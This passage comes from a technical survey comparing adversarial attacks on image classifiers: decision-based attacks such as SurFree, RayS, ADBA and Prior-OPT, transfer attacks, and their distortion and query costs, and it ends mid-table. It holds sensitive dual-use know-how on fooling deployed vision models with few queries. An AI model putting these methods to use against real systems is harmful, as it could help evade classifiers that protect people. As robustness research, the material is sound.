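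SurFree uses circles too, but never estimates a normal. At each step it picks a random direction. This direction and the line from the original to the current boundary point define a plane, and SurFree tries points on the circle in that plane. A point at an angle θ from the line is cos θ times as far from the original as the current point, so a successful turn of 10 degrees shortens the perturbation by 1.5% and one of 30 degrees by 13%. Most turns fail, but each takes only a few queries, whereas HopSkipJump may use hundreds before it moves.

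*Triangle Attack* (2021) also avoids estimating gradients. It constructs triangles in a randomly chosen plane from the original image, the current adversarial example and a third point, and moves to the third point if the model misclassifies it. It saves more queries by not returning to the boundary at every step.

Many of these attacks also reduce the number of dimensions. QEBA estimates the normal as HopSkipJump does, but draws its probes from a smaller space, such as one of smooth, low-frequency patterns. SurFree and Triangle Attack also use low-frequency patterns. By the cosine formula, cutting the dimensions by a factor of 16 makes the estimate four times as accurate within the smaller space. However, the shortest perturbation may lie partly outside that space.

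*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that a small space can suffice. Near a given image, where the network is roughly linear, the minimum L2 perturbation is a combination of the gradients of the logits, so with 1,000 classes it lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 150,528 for the full image space. However, this smaller space differs from image to image, and finding it exactly requires gradients that the attacker lacks. Liu and colleagues approximate a useful space by taking gradients from another model and using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress them. They report that confining existing attacks to this space consistently improved them, even when the other model had a different architecture and training data.

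### Ray search

Ray-search attacks look for the direction in which an error is closest to the original image. Let g(d) be the distance from the image to the first error along direction d. The minimum perturbation is the smallest value of g, and binary search can measure g for any direction. An early attack called OPT estimates the slope of g by finite differences, so it needs a binary search for each direction it tests.

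Its successor, Sign-OPT, replaces most of these searches with single queries. It turns the direction slightly and queries the point at the current distance g(d) along the new direction. If the model still misclassifies that point, the new direction is at least as good as the old one, and otherwise it is worse. Each query thus gives the sign of the change in g, and Sign-OPT combines these signs to estimate the slope of g.

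RayS avoids estimating gradients by searching only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. An L∞ perturbation that uses its full budget everywhere has this form. RayS starts with every value moving up and reverses the values in blocks, first halves of the image, then quarters, then eighths, keeping each reversal that brings the decision boundary closer. Neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign, so the large blocks make quick progress early on.

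*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure gradually approximates the sign of the true gradient, the direction that a single-step white-box attack would use. Blocks that contain pixels with conflicting signs slow it down because the gains and losses cancel. The paper's proposed attack starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies and keeps coherent regions together when it flips signs. A partial approximation can be enough. In earlier results that the paper cites, getting the signs right for the top 20% to 30% of gradients gave success rates above 70%.

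ADBA follows the same scheme but measures distances less precisely. RayS finds the distance for a candidate to an accuracy of 0.001, which takes about 10 queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, point out that the attacker only needs to know which of two candidates is better. ADBA tries both at the same distance. If only one causes an error, that one wins. If both do, it tries a smaller distance, and if neither does, a larger one. (If neither works at the current best distance, ADBA drops both.)

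Suppose each of the two candidates independently causes an error at the chosen distance with probability a. The test then separates them with probability 2a(1 − a), which is highest when a = 1/2, so the best test distance is the median of the distribution of boundary distances. At that distance, the test separates a pair half the time, so it takes two rounds of two queries on average, or four queries. In experiments on six ImageNet models, the version that uses the median averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

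### Distortion as a function of queries

An operating characteristic describes a query-based attack at only one query count. To show how the perturbation shrinks as the attack runs, researchers plot the average or median distortion against the number of queries.

The ranking of the attacks can change completely along this second axis. Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on several models. The table gives the mean distortion on one of these models, Inception-v4, converted from L2 norms at its input size of 299 by 299 pixels.

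| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| GeoDA | 14.4 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| SurFree | 25.4 | 18.9 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 37.1 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 42.7 | 23.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

Of the five attacks, Triangle Attack has the smallest mean perturbation at 1,000 queries and the largest at 10,000, while Sign-OPT goes from largest to smallest. An attacker who can make only a few hundred queries without being noticed would therefore choose a different attack from a researcher who wants the tightest bound on the minimum perturbation. The median perturbations are probably smaller than these means.

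Early attacks needed far more queries. The first decision-based attack, the Boundary Attack of 2017, walks randomly along the boundary and keeps a step if it stays adversarial and gets closer to the original. According to Maho and colleagues, it needs around a million queries per image, while later attacks, including HopSkipJump and QEBA, need tens of thousands, and GeoDA needs a few thousand. When they wrote in 2021, SurFree and RayS were the only decision-based attacks whose papers reported results on ImageNet with fewer than 1,000 queries. These papers did not all use the same target distortion, so the figures show only the rough scale of the improvement.

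Maho and colleagues compared SurFree, RayS, GeoDA and QEBA on an EfficientNet to choose a black-box attack for the RoBIC benchmark. They plotted the half-distortion, the distortion that halves the model's accuracy, against the number of queries. SurFree and RayS levelled off within 3,000 queries, while GeoDA and QEBA were still improving after 5,000. SurFree ended with much lower distortion than RayS, as expected, because RayS minimises L∞ and RoBIC measures L2. RoBIC therefore uses SurFree alone, with 5,000 queries "to be sure to reach the optimal value".

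### Why a flat curve is not the minimum

An attack's curve of distortion against queries flattens when the attack stops finding improvements, even if smaller perturbations exist. Triangle Attack's mean distortion on Inception-v4 fell by only 7% between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, from 11.7 to 10.9. Sign-OPT reached 4.3 on the same images, so the mean minimum distortion is at most 4.3. White-box attacks usually find much smaller perturbations than query-based attacks do.

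An attack can stall at a local minimum, where every small change of direction makes the perturbation longer although a different part of the boundary is closer. It can also stall because it searches only some directions. RayS, for example, changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. If the weights of a linear classifier follow a bell curve, the best such direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the shortest L2 perturbation, so the perturbation stays at least 25% longer than the L2 minimum however many queries RayS makes. Similarly, an attack restricted to smooth patterns can't find a shorter perturbation that isn't smooth.

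Random search also slows down as it approaches a good direction, because fewer random turns improve on the current direction and each gain is smaller. A long run of failed turns can then be mistaken for convergence.

Later results cast doubt on SurFree's plateau. In tests by Ma and colleagues, SurFree's mean perturbation shrank by another 40% between 5,000 and 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, and by 38% on a vision transformer. The different models and measures may explain some of the disagreement with RoBIC. The half-distortion depends on the middle of the distribution and can stay flat while the perturbations for harder images keep shrinking. RoBIC's rounding at every iteration may also erase very small improvements.

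### What a few hundred queries can do now

ADBA shows how much faster attacks have become when a moderately large perturbation is enough. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified photographs on each of six ImageNet models, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. On a ResNet-50, the median number of queries was 721 for RayS and 273 for the better version of ADBA, and both succeeded on about 99% of images. ADBA's median L∞ distance was therefore about 0.05 after 273 queries, which equals a distortion of up to 12.75 because ADBA moves every pixel value by the same amount. On a vision transformer, it reached the same median distance after 202 queries.

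Across the six models, roughly 90% of ADBA's attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries, compared with about 80% for RayS and under 30% for OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. The median query counts for the last three are misleading because they can only describe successful attacks. HopSkipJump's median on the ResNet-50 was 401, lower than RayS's, but it succeeded on only 12.7% of images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues call ADBA the state of the art for untargeted L∞ attacks before their own, and TtBA the most efficient of the attacks that estimate a normal. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) chose both as the query-based test attacks in *OTI*. But ADBA's results are for L∞, and a distortion near 13 is far above what L2 attacks reach with several thousand queries. In these comparisons, attacks that also use a source model produce the smallest L2 perturbations.

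### How noise in the answers disturbs the search

Finite differences depend on tiny changes in the scores, so a little noise can overwhelm them. Aithal and Li studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the model's output probabilities. On an Inception v3 network, with β = 0.00001, a random probe changed the probability of a typical class by an average of 0.00000005. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 is 2,000 times as large, but still much too small to change most predictions. Accuracy hardly fell even with noise of up to 0.02.

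The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but averaging n answers reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. The attacker would have to repeat a single probe four million times to bring the noise down to the size of that average change. A larger step size β would make the change easier to detect, but the slope over a longer step approximates the gradient less accurately.

In targeted attacks on ImageNet images, NES succeeded on all images when there was no noise, on 80% with noise of 0.000001, and on 20% with noise of 0.0001. However, the attacks used their default settings, which their developers had chosen for models without noise. An attacker who knew about the defence might do better with larger steps.

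Noise also weakens decision-based attacks. Near the boundary, the top two classes have almost equal probabilities, so even slight noise can change the predicted label and mislead the binary search, as happened with smoothed classifiers. A label-only version of NES succeeded on 90% of images without noise, 85% with noise of 0.0001 and 45% with noise of 0.001. Sign-OPT's success rate fell from 100% to 30% and then to zero, but its rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small test set.

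Aithal and Li also report that rounding the outputs to as few as two bits did not weaken ZOO or AutoZOOM. This is puzzling, because such coarse rounding should hide most of the small changes that both attacks measure.

Dong and colleagues also found that randomised defences were generally more robust to query-based attacks. RoBIC's black-box test requires a deterministic model. Adding noise only to the outputs makes the search harder, as hiding the probabilities does, but does not move the underlying model's decision boundary.

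### Using a source model as a guide

Random probes rarely point in a useful direction, and the gradient of another model, called the source, can point in a much better one. Suya and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining a source model with queries to the target. Some attacks use the source to choose a starting point or the directions to probe. Others use the target's outputs to make the source more like the target, for example by training the source further on those outputs.

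The danger in following the source is that its gradient may be wrong for the target. SQBA, which Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) introduced in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, gives the source's gradient a weight that its developers chose by experiment. Prior-OPT, the attack by Ma and colleagues, measures how useful the gradient is and sets the weight accordingly. In each iteration it does the following:

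1. Find where the current direction crosses the source model's boundary, and compute the gradient there. This takes no queries to the target.
2. Draw random directions at right angles to that gradient, test each with one query as Sign-OPT does, and add up the signed results to get a single combined direction.
3. Use binary search on the target to measure how quickly the boundary distance changes along the source's gradient and along the combined random direction.
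4. Weight the two directions by these slopes, and update the search direction.

A useless source gradient has a slope near zero, so it gets little weight. A good one can save thousands of queries. On an ImageNet photograph, 200 random probes alone give a cosine of about 0.03 with the true gradient of the boundary distance. Under the formulas by Ma and colleagues, adding a source gradient with a cosine of just 0.1 raises the cosine of the combined estimate to slightly over 0.1. Reaching that with random probes alone would take about 2,500 of them.

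The following table shows mean distortions on Inception-v4, again converted from L2 norms. The attack in the last row starts from a direction found by running PGD on the source.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no source | 42.7 | 23.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| SQBA, one source | 11.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Prior-OPT, one source | 24.3 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
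| Prior-OPT, two sources | 20.9 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Prior-OPT, one source, PGD start | 11.3 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

With two sources, Prior-OPT's distortion after 5,000 queries was less than half of Sign-OPT's after 10,000. Starting from a PGD direction halved the distortion at 1,000 queries but left it slightly higher at 10,000, possibly because the search settled near a less favourable part of the boundary.

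Prior-OPT's results depend heavily on how closely the source resembles the target. Against a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with only a ResNet-50 as its source reached a mean distortion of 3.4 after 10,000 queries, worse than the 3.0 Sign-OPT reached with no source. Adding ConViT, a second source whose design is closer to a transformer's, lowered the distortion to 2.4. Against Swin, another transformer, one source lowered the distortion only from 6.5 to 6.3, but five sources lowered it to 1.7.

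Source models also helped less in targeted attacks. With two source models on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT was well ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries but behind it at 20,000. A direction that leads to the chosen class on the target model may not lead to that class on a source model, so Prior-OPT has to aim for a different class on the source model.

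## How much distortion transfer attacks need

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker computes the whole perturbation on a source model and submits the result to the target without any further search. The required perturbation size depends mainly on how well a direction computed on the source model works against the target.

### Why perturbations carry over

Two linear classifiers share adversarial directions whenever the angle between their weights is below 90 degrees. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly explained transfer between deep networks by saying that perturbations align with the models' weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) notes that the evidence for this alignment came from small images and that a later study did not find the same alignment in ImageNet models.

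*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten explanations from the literature for why attacks transfer, several of which overlap. Models trained for the same task may have similar gradients, particularly where the loss changes smoothly. The directions that lead to errors may span large subspaces that partly overlap between models. Models may also rely on the same "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that people can't perceive, so that disturbing one pattern misleads many models. Researchers tested most of these ideas with simple attacks, large budgets and undefended targets, so the evidence for each is limited.

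Similarity between networks has so far been an unreliable predictor of whether attacks transfer between them. Klause and Bunzel compared the internal activations of many convolutional networks and trained a regression model to predict how often attacks would transfer. The model was more than 90% accurate for some attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

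### Why minimal perturbations carry over badly

A minimum perturbation computed on the source model only just reaches that model's decision boundary. If both models are linear and the image is equally far from both boundaries, the perturbation does not reach the target model's boundary unless the shortest paths to the two boundaries are the same.

Experiments show the same shortfall. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks fooled their source models on nearly every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. In one targeted test, success on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% as the attack kept running. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the source models will therefore fail on many images that would have fooled the target if it had run longer.

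Running an attack for more steps can also fit the perturbation too closely to the source model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks, computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs on a ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested them on other models. The single-step fast gradient sign method fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images. Taking ten smaller steps (I-FGSM) raised this to 99.6% but lowered success on VGG-16 from 54.6% to 36.5%.

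### Momentum and transformed inputs

Attackers can make the perturbation's direction less specific to the source model. The simplest way is to use momentum, which adds part of each earlier gradient to the current one. Gradient components that keep the same sign across steps build up, while those that alternate in sign cancel out.

DI, short for diverse inputs, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before computing each gradient. This favours patterns that still work after resizing over those that depend on one exact alignment with the source model's filters. Developers randomly resize training images for a similar reason, to stop a model from memorising them. DEM extends DI by averaging the gradients from several differently resized copies.

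The table gives success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The last column is the average over seven undefended targets, four of them wholly or partly transformer-based.

| Attack on a ResNet-50 source | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (FGSM) | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
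| Momentum and DI | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| DEM | 93.1% | 48.2% | 76.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

OPS, the strongest transformation attack in the benchmark, combines many transformations with random changes to the image. With a distortion of up to 16, it fools even transformers most of the time using a single convolutional source model. White-box attacks on undefended models succeed on every image at much smaller distortions.

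Other methods look for a perturbation that stays effective when it shifts slightly. MEF, for example, samples points around the current image and looks for a region where the loss is high throughout. This raised the average over the same seven targets to 86.7%. A third group changes the source model's internal features, since features in the middle layers tend to be less specific to one model than the final scores are.

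### Several sources at once

An attacker with several source models can average their losses, logits or gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) treats transforming the input as an implicit version of this, because a network that receives a resized image behaves like a slightly different network. The paper also reports that using more transformed copies generally increases success.

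A linear calculation shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose that the shortest directions for any two models, the target included, have a cosine of c. The average direction of T sources then has a cosine with the target's shortest direction of

c√T / √(1 + (T − 1)c).

For c = 0.1, one source gives a cosine of 0.10, so the perturbation has to be ten times the minimum length. Most of the gain from adding sources comes from the first few. Three sources reduce the length to 6.3 times the minimum, five to 5.3 times and twenty to 3.8 times. Even an unlimited number leaves it at 3.2 times, because the target has peculiarities that no source shares.

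### Why success rate alone misleads

An undefended target might have a minimum distortion of 0.2 on some image, and a robust source a minimum of 2.5. If the cosine between their shortest directions is 0.1, the source's direction fools the target at a distortion of 2. The perturbation of 2.5 that fools the source therefore also fools the target and counts as a successful transfer, even though it is more than twelve times the target's minimum.

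With the roles reversed, the undefended model supplies a perturbation of 0.2, which is too small to fool a model whose minimum is 2.5, so the transfer would count as a failure even if the two directions matched perfectly. Success rate therefore tends to rise with the robustness of the source and fall with the robustness of the target, even when the directions match equally well. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon made this argument in 2023 and proposed a measure that separates the quality of the direction from the size of the perturbation.

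A common budget removes part of the problem, since every source then has the same limit, but it still gives success at only one limit. The distortion can also vary within an L∞ budget, taking any value up to 16/255 when that is the limit. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 transfer attacks at that budget using several measures of visible change. All of them changed images more visibly than an ordinary PGD attack, by amounts that varied greatly between attacks.

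### A score based on distortion

For each image, Maho and colleagues record the smallest distortion along the source's direction at which the target errs:

d = min{δ : the target misclassifies x + δu},

where u is the source's direction, scaled to have a root mean square of 1. The distances for all the images give an operating characteristic for that pair of source and target. Because only the direction counts, changing the transfer attack's own budget made hardly any difference.

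They place this curve between two others for the same target, one from white-box attacks and one from query-based attacks. If P(D) is the share of images on which an attack succeeds within distortion D, the transferability score is

T = ∫ [P_transfer(D) − P_black-box(D)] dD / ∫ [P_white-box(D) − P_black-box(D)] dD.

The area between two such curves is the difference between their mean distortions, so the score reduces to

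T = (mean black-box − mean transfer) / (mean black-box − mean white-box).

A score of 1 means the source's directions were as good on average as a white-box attack's. A score of 0 means they were as good as the query-based attack's, and a negative score means they were worse than that.

With mean distortions of 10 for the query-based attack, 5 for the transfer attack and 0.2 for the white-box attack, T is 5 / 9.8, or 0.51. The transfer attack is about halfway between the other two on this scale, but it needs 25 times the white-box distortion. For T to reach 0.9, the transfer attack's mean would have to fall to 1.18, which is still about six times the white-box mean.

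### Results for 48 models

Maho and colleagues used 47 ImageNet classifiers from a public library and one adversarially trained ResNet-50, each as both source and target. They tested on 100 validation images that all 48 models classified correctly. For the white-box curve, they kept the smallest distortion that any of BP, DeepFool, I-FGSM and PGD found for each image. For the query-based curve, they did the same with SurFree, RayS and GeoDA, allowing each attack 2,000 queries.

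DI did best of the three transfer attacks tested. TAIG, which combines transformed inputs with gradients averaged along a path, was close behind. DWP, which creates variants of the source model by removing some of its weights, did much worse than both. The main comparisons exclude source models with the same kind of architecture as the target, which leaves the attacker about 45 to choose from.

| How the attacker chooses | DI, one source | DI, three sources | TAIG, one source | TAIG, three sources |
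|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 | −0.12 | 0.40 |
| By success rate | −0.21 | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.45 |
| By similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| By distortion needed on other models | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| By similarity and distortion (FiT) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Best for each image, in hindsight | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Transfer attacks from one random source needed more distortion on average than the query-based attacks. Choosing a single source by success rate required even more, as expected from the argument about robust sources. Three random sources needed much less than one, and only slightly more than the best single source for each image.

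If the reference attacks again had mean distortions of 10 and 0.2, the DI scores for one source would correspond to means of 11.6 for a random choice, 6.1 for FiT and 4.9 for the best choice. With three sources, these means would fall to 5.8, 3.7 and 2.9. The best result in the table would still be almost 15 times the white-box mean of 0.2.

Some models were good or bad sources for almost every target. Attacks from a distilled version of PiT, a vision transformer, transferred well to every target, while those from DPN68b transferred badly to all of them. Attacks usually transferred better between similar architectures, with scores near 0.7 between MobileNetV2 and RexNet models. However, EfficientNet-B0 was a better source for one MixNet model than another MixNet was.

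The best source also depends on the image. For a typical target, the leading source was best on only about 60% of images. Using one source for all images gave a DI score below 0.5, even with the best possible choice.

### Choosing a source before attacking

FiT, the selection rule that Maho and colleagues propose, multiplies two numbers. The first measures how similar the source is to the target by comparing their predicted classes on 200 unaltered images, which takes 200 queries once per target. The second measures how well the source's direction for this image transfers to the attacker's other models. FiT applies the line search to each of these models and takes the inverse of the average distortion, so a direction that fools them with small perturbations scores highly.

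The second number alone gives a DI score of 0.38 with one source and requires no advance queries to the target. The 200 similarity queries add only 0.02, so the attacker can learn most of what matters from models they already have.

The distortion a transfer attack needs can depend heavily on the source model. On one photograph of a tram, fooling a DPN92 network took a distortion of 6.9 with the best source, 7.5 with the one FiT chose, 33 with a random one, and 129 with the worst, enough to destroy the picture.

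Maho and colleagues also tried directions from ordinary white-box attacks. With the best source for each image, PGD and I-FGSM scored 0.29, BP scored 0.27 and DeepFool scored 0.03, compared with 0.52 for DI. Directions meant to fool one model therefore transfer poorly, even when the line search can lengthen the perturbation. However, DeepFool and BP often beat DI when an image needed only a small distortion. Letting FiT choose the attack as well as the source raised its score from 0.40 to 0.48.

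### How far to trust the score

An attacker has to query the target to find the shortest step along a direction that fools the target, so an attacker who can't make queries will need more distortion than these scores imply to be equally sure of success.

However, the score does not account for the number of queries, so a transfer attack that matches the query-based attacks scores zero even if it used a dozen queries and they used 2,000. The zero point also depends on how well the query-based attacks did. Maho and colleagues judged 2,000 queries enough for convergence, but in later tests by Ma and colleagues, GeoDA's mean distortion halved between 2,000 and 10,000 queries. If the black-box mean in the earlier example fell from 10 to 5, the same transfer attack would score zero instead of 0.51.

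The choice of images may matter too. A photograph that all 48 models classify correctly is probably clearer than average and further from the models' decision boundaries, which would make the distortions larger. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower a score that compares three means on the same images.

A few hard images can change those means a lot. Suppose that 99 of the 100 images need a distortion of 5 and the last one needs 129, as the tram does with its worst source. The mean rises from 5 to 6.2, and the score falls from 0.51 to 0.38. The negative score for random sources may therefore be partly due to a minority of very bad transfers. For the one target whose full curves Maho and colleagues plot, a random source had an almost even chance of doing worse than the query-based attacks. Computing the score with medians would show whether the typical image follows the same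 pattern as the mean.

### Finding the size without queries

A spare model can take the place of the line search. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, divide the available models into a training group, which supplies the gradients, and a validation group, which decides when the perturbation is large enough. Their method works as follows:

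1. Run a fixed-budget transfer attack on the training group with a small L∞ budget.
2. Compute the validation group's probability for the correct class. If it is below a chosen threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise, increase the budget and continue from the current perturbation.

The main version tries budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The threshold is a safety margin, because a low probability on the validation group means the image is well past that group's boundary. The attack would stop too soon if the two groups were the same, so Liu, Zhang and Zhang choose groups between which perturbations transfer poorly.

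On an undefended Inception-ResNet-v2, they compared this method with attacks that use one budget for all images. For an attack combining momentum, DI and small shifts of the image, the best fixed budget gave a success rate of 63.9%. Adapting the budget raised this to 69.4% and lowered the typical budget of a successful attack (the harmonic mean) from 8.7 to 7.4. For a stronger attack that also mixes in other images, adapting the budget raised the success rate from 68.1% to 82.5% and lowered the typical budget from 8.0 to 7.7.

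These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works as a pure transfer attack, because Liu, Zhang and Zhang chose the threshold by querying the target. They consider the number of queries small, but an attacker who cannot query the target would have to set the threshold from experience. A threshold chosen in advance may still work, since the method won a 2021 contest among 1,559 teams who had no access to the defending models. The five budgets are also coarse, so an image that needs 5 steps gets 8, whereas a line search would stop close to 5.

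### Faults in fixed-budget comparisons

Most papers on transfer attacks still compare success rates at a single distortion budget, and the comparisons have often been unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks based on transformed inputs used different numbers of copies of the image. When they gave five such attacks the same number of copies, DI, the oldest, came first in every test. In the 2026 benchmark, DEM, which is essentially DI with several copies, also beats many later attacks.

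Similar problems have persisted, and Wang and colleagues conclude that some papers left out relevant competitors. In their benchmark, the momentum variants AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9% across all 13 models, while the older VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%.

The number of steps also complicates comparisons between attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while Suya and colleagues found that most targeted attacks kept improving well past the usual 40. A fixed number of steps can therefore bias a comparison in either direction, and Suya and colleagues recommend equal running time instead. In one of their comparisons, MIDI-FGSM was slightly weaker than SMI-FGSM at equal steps but stronger at equal time, because each of its steps took about half as long.

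Easy tests can also hide differences between attacks. With a large enough perturbation budget, almost any attack on an ordinary model succeeds nearly every time. When Suya and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255 in harder tests, success rates sometimes fell below 60% and the ranking of the attacks changed.

### Strongly defended targets

Success rates against robust models can overstate an attack's effect. Wang and colleagues count every image that the target gets wrong, including any that it would get wrong without an attack. Even the weakest attacks on their adversarially trained target scored between 39% and 40%, so most of that is probably ordinary error. If so, OPS, which scored 60.9%, would have caused errors on only about another 21% of images.

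Djilani and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changed predictions. They attacked robust ImageNet models with an L∞ budget of 4/255, using 5,000 validation images. Most of their attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against an undefended ResNet-50. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, ten transfer attacks with an ordinary source model succeeded on 1.0% to 2.9% of images, while the white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. Against Swin-L, a much larger robust transformer, the transfer attacks succeeded on 0.2% to 1.1% and AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0%.

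Even at the larger budget of 16/255, every pure transfer attack with an ordinary source succeeded at most 20% of the time against standard adversarial training. RoBIC's white-box attack halved the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a distortion of about 2.5. The models and norms differ, but the gap between transfer and white-box attacks on these targets is clearly large.

Against robust targets, using a robust source model instead of an ordinary one narrowed the gap a little, raising success rates by about 6.4 percentage points on average. One attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. But against the undefended ResNet-50, using the robust source lowered success rates by an average of 35 points.

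This reversal supports Maho and colleagues' argument about size and direction. With a small fixed budget, a robust source can no longer succeed through a huge perturbation, and its directions work poorly on ordinary targets. Djilani and colleagues also measured the cosine between models' gradients and found that robust targets were closer to robust sources than to ordinary sources, even when the architectures were very different.

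Whether the source model is robust seems to matter more than how robust it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found no consistent relation between a source's accuracy under AutoAttack and how well its perturbations transferred, with correlations for individual attacks ranging from −0.5 to 0.5.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can combine ordinary and adversarially trained source models. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used four ordinary models and two adversarially trained ones. Its method favours perturbations that are close to a good solution for every source model and lie where the loss is flat. It improved success against adversarially trained targets by a wide margin.

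### Many source models

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker gains from using many source models. Maho and colleagues attacked xCiT-nano, a small transformer-like network, by averaging the logits of random source models, which they added one at a time. The score improved little after the fifth source. Twenty random sources reached 0.47, while three chosen by the selection method FiT reached 0.56.

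Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, kept seeing gains up to 64 sources. They attacked 100 photographs with an L∞ budget of 8/255, aiming for a chosen wrong class, and found that success on undefended targets followed

success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of sources and α and C are constants fitted to each case. Each doubling of T adds the same amount, so going from 8 sources to 64 gains as much as going from 1 to 8. The formula has to fail eventually, because success can't exceed 100%.

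Differences in how attacks combine their source models may explain much of the disagreement. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that when an attacker simply averages the gradients of many ordinary models, the gradients increasingly cancel until the attack nearly stalls. The logarithmic growth appeared only with methods that reduce the variation between gradients or favour directions on which the models agree. Simple averaging with momentum still improved as they added source models, but did worse than these methods.

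Their untargeted test is the most informative about small perturbations. They reduced the budget to 2/255 because success rates at larger budgets soon reached 100%. With enough well-combined source models, then, a distortion in the low single digits (out of 255) can fool undefended classifiers on most images. This is far less than the 16/255 that benchmarks commonly allow, but still well above what white-box attacks need.

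Large ensembles also improved targeted attacks on defended models, by more than 20 percentage points for two adversarially trained ones. But at least one of these two used ensemble adversarial training, an early and weak defence. Liu, Zhang and Zhang cut the accuracy of a model of that type from 99.9% to 10.0% with a white-box PGD attack at 4/255. So the improvement doesn't show that a larger number of ordinary source models would overcome the defences in *RobustBlack*.

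More recent work confirms the benefit of extra sources and reduces the computation they require. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), every ensemble attack tested did better with six sources than with four, and better still with eight. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) uses only some of the sources at each step and changes the selection as the attack proceeds. Using two of four sources at a time gave an average success rate of 44.4% in 3.1 minutes, compared with 45.2% in 5.4 minutes using all four.

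A better attack can matter more than a larger collection of source models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested attacks on multimodal models, which take in both images and text. Its attack succeeded 60.0% of the time with one source model, while an earlier method, FOA-Attack, succeeded 46.2% of the time with three.

All these scaling results are success rates at fixed budgets, so they don't directly show how the required distortion falls as sources are added. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) measured distance for an attack that also queries the target. After 5,000 queries, the attack's median L2 norm was 2.90 with one source and 1.63 with five.

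## The three kinds of attack compared on the same model

Separate studies of white-box, query-based and transfer attacks use different models, images and norms, so their results show only roughly how far apart the three kinds of attack are. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers ran different kinds of attack on the same models and measured distortion in the same way. One plots curves for all three kinds on a single classifier. The other, RoBIC, gives white-box and query-based half-distortions for 16 classifiers.

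### Three curves for one classifier

CoaT-Lite small, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, is the classifier with curves for all three kinds of attack. It is one of the 48 targets in the transfer study by Maho and colleagues. The pooled white-box attacks succeeded on half of the 100 photographs by a distortion of 0.19. The pooled decision-based attacks, with 2,000 queries each, needed a distortion of 9.7 to succeed on half, 51 times as much.

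The transfer results vary widely with the source model. A DI attack from a single randomly chosen source has almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the decision-based attacks. This is not limited to CoaT-Lite. Across all 2,304 source-target pairs in the study, negative transferability scores (worse than the query-based attacks) outnumbered positive ones.

For this classifier, then, white-box attacks are far ahead, while transfer and query-based attacks overlap, although the transfer attacks use far fewer queries.

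### The gap on sixteen models

RoBIC leaves out transfer attacks but covers more models and ten times as many photographs. Maho and colleagues ran one white-box attack (BP) and one decision-based attack (SurFree, with 5,000 queries). The table lists ten of their 16 models. The last column is the black-box half-distortion divided by the white-box half-distortion.

| Model | Clean accuracy | White-box | Black-box | Ratio |
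|---|---|---|---|---|
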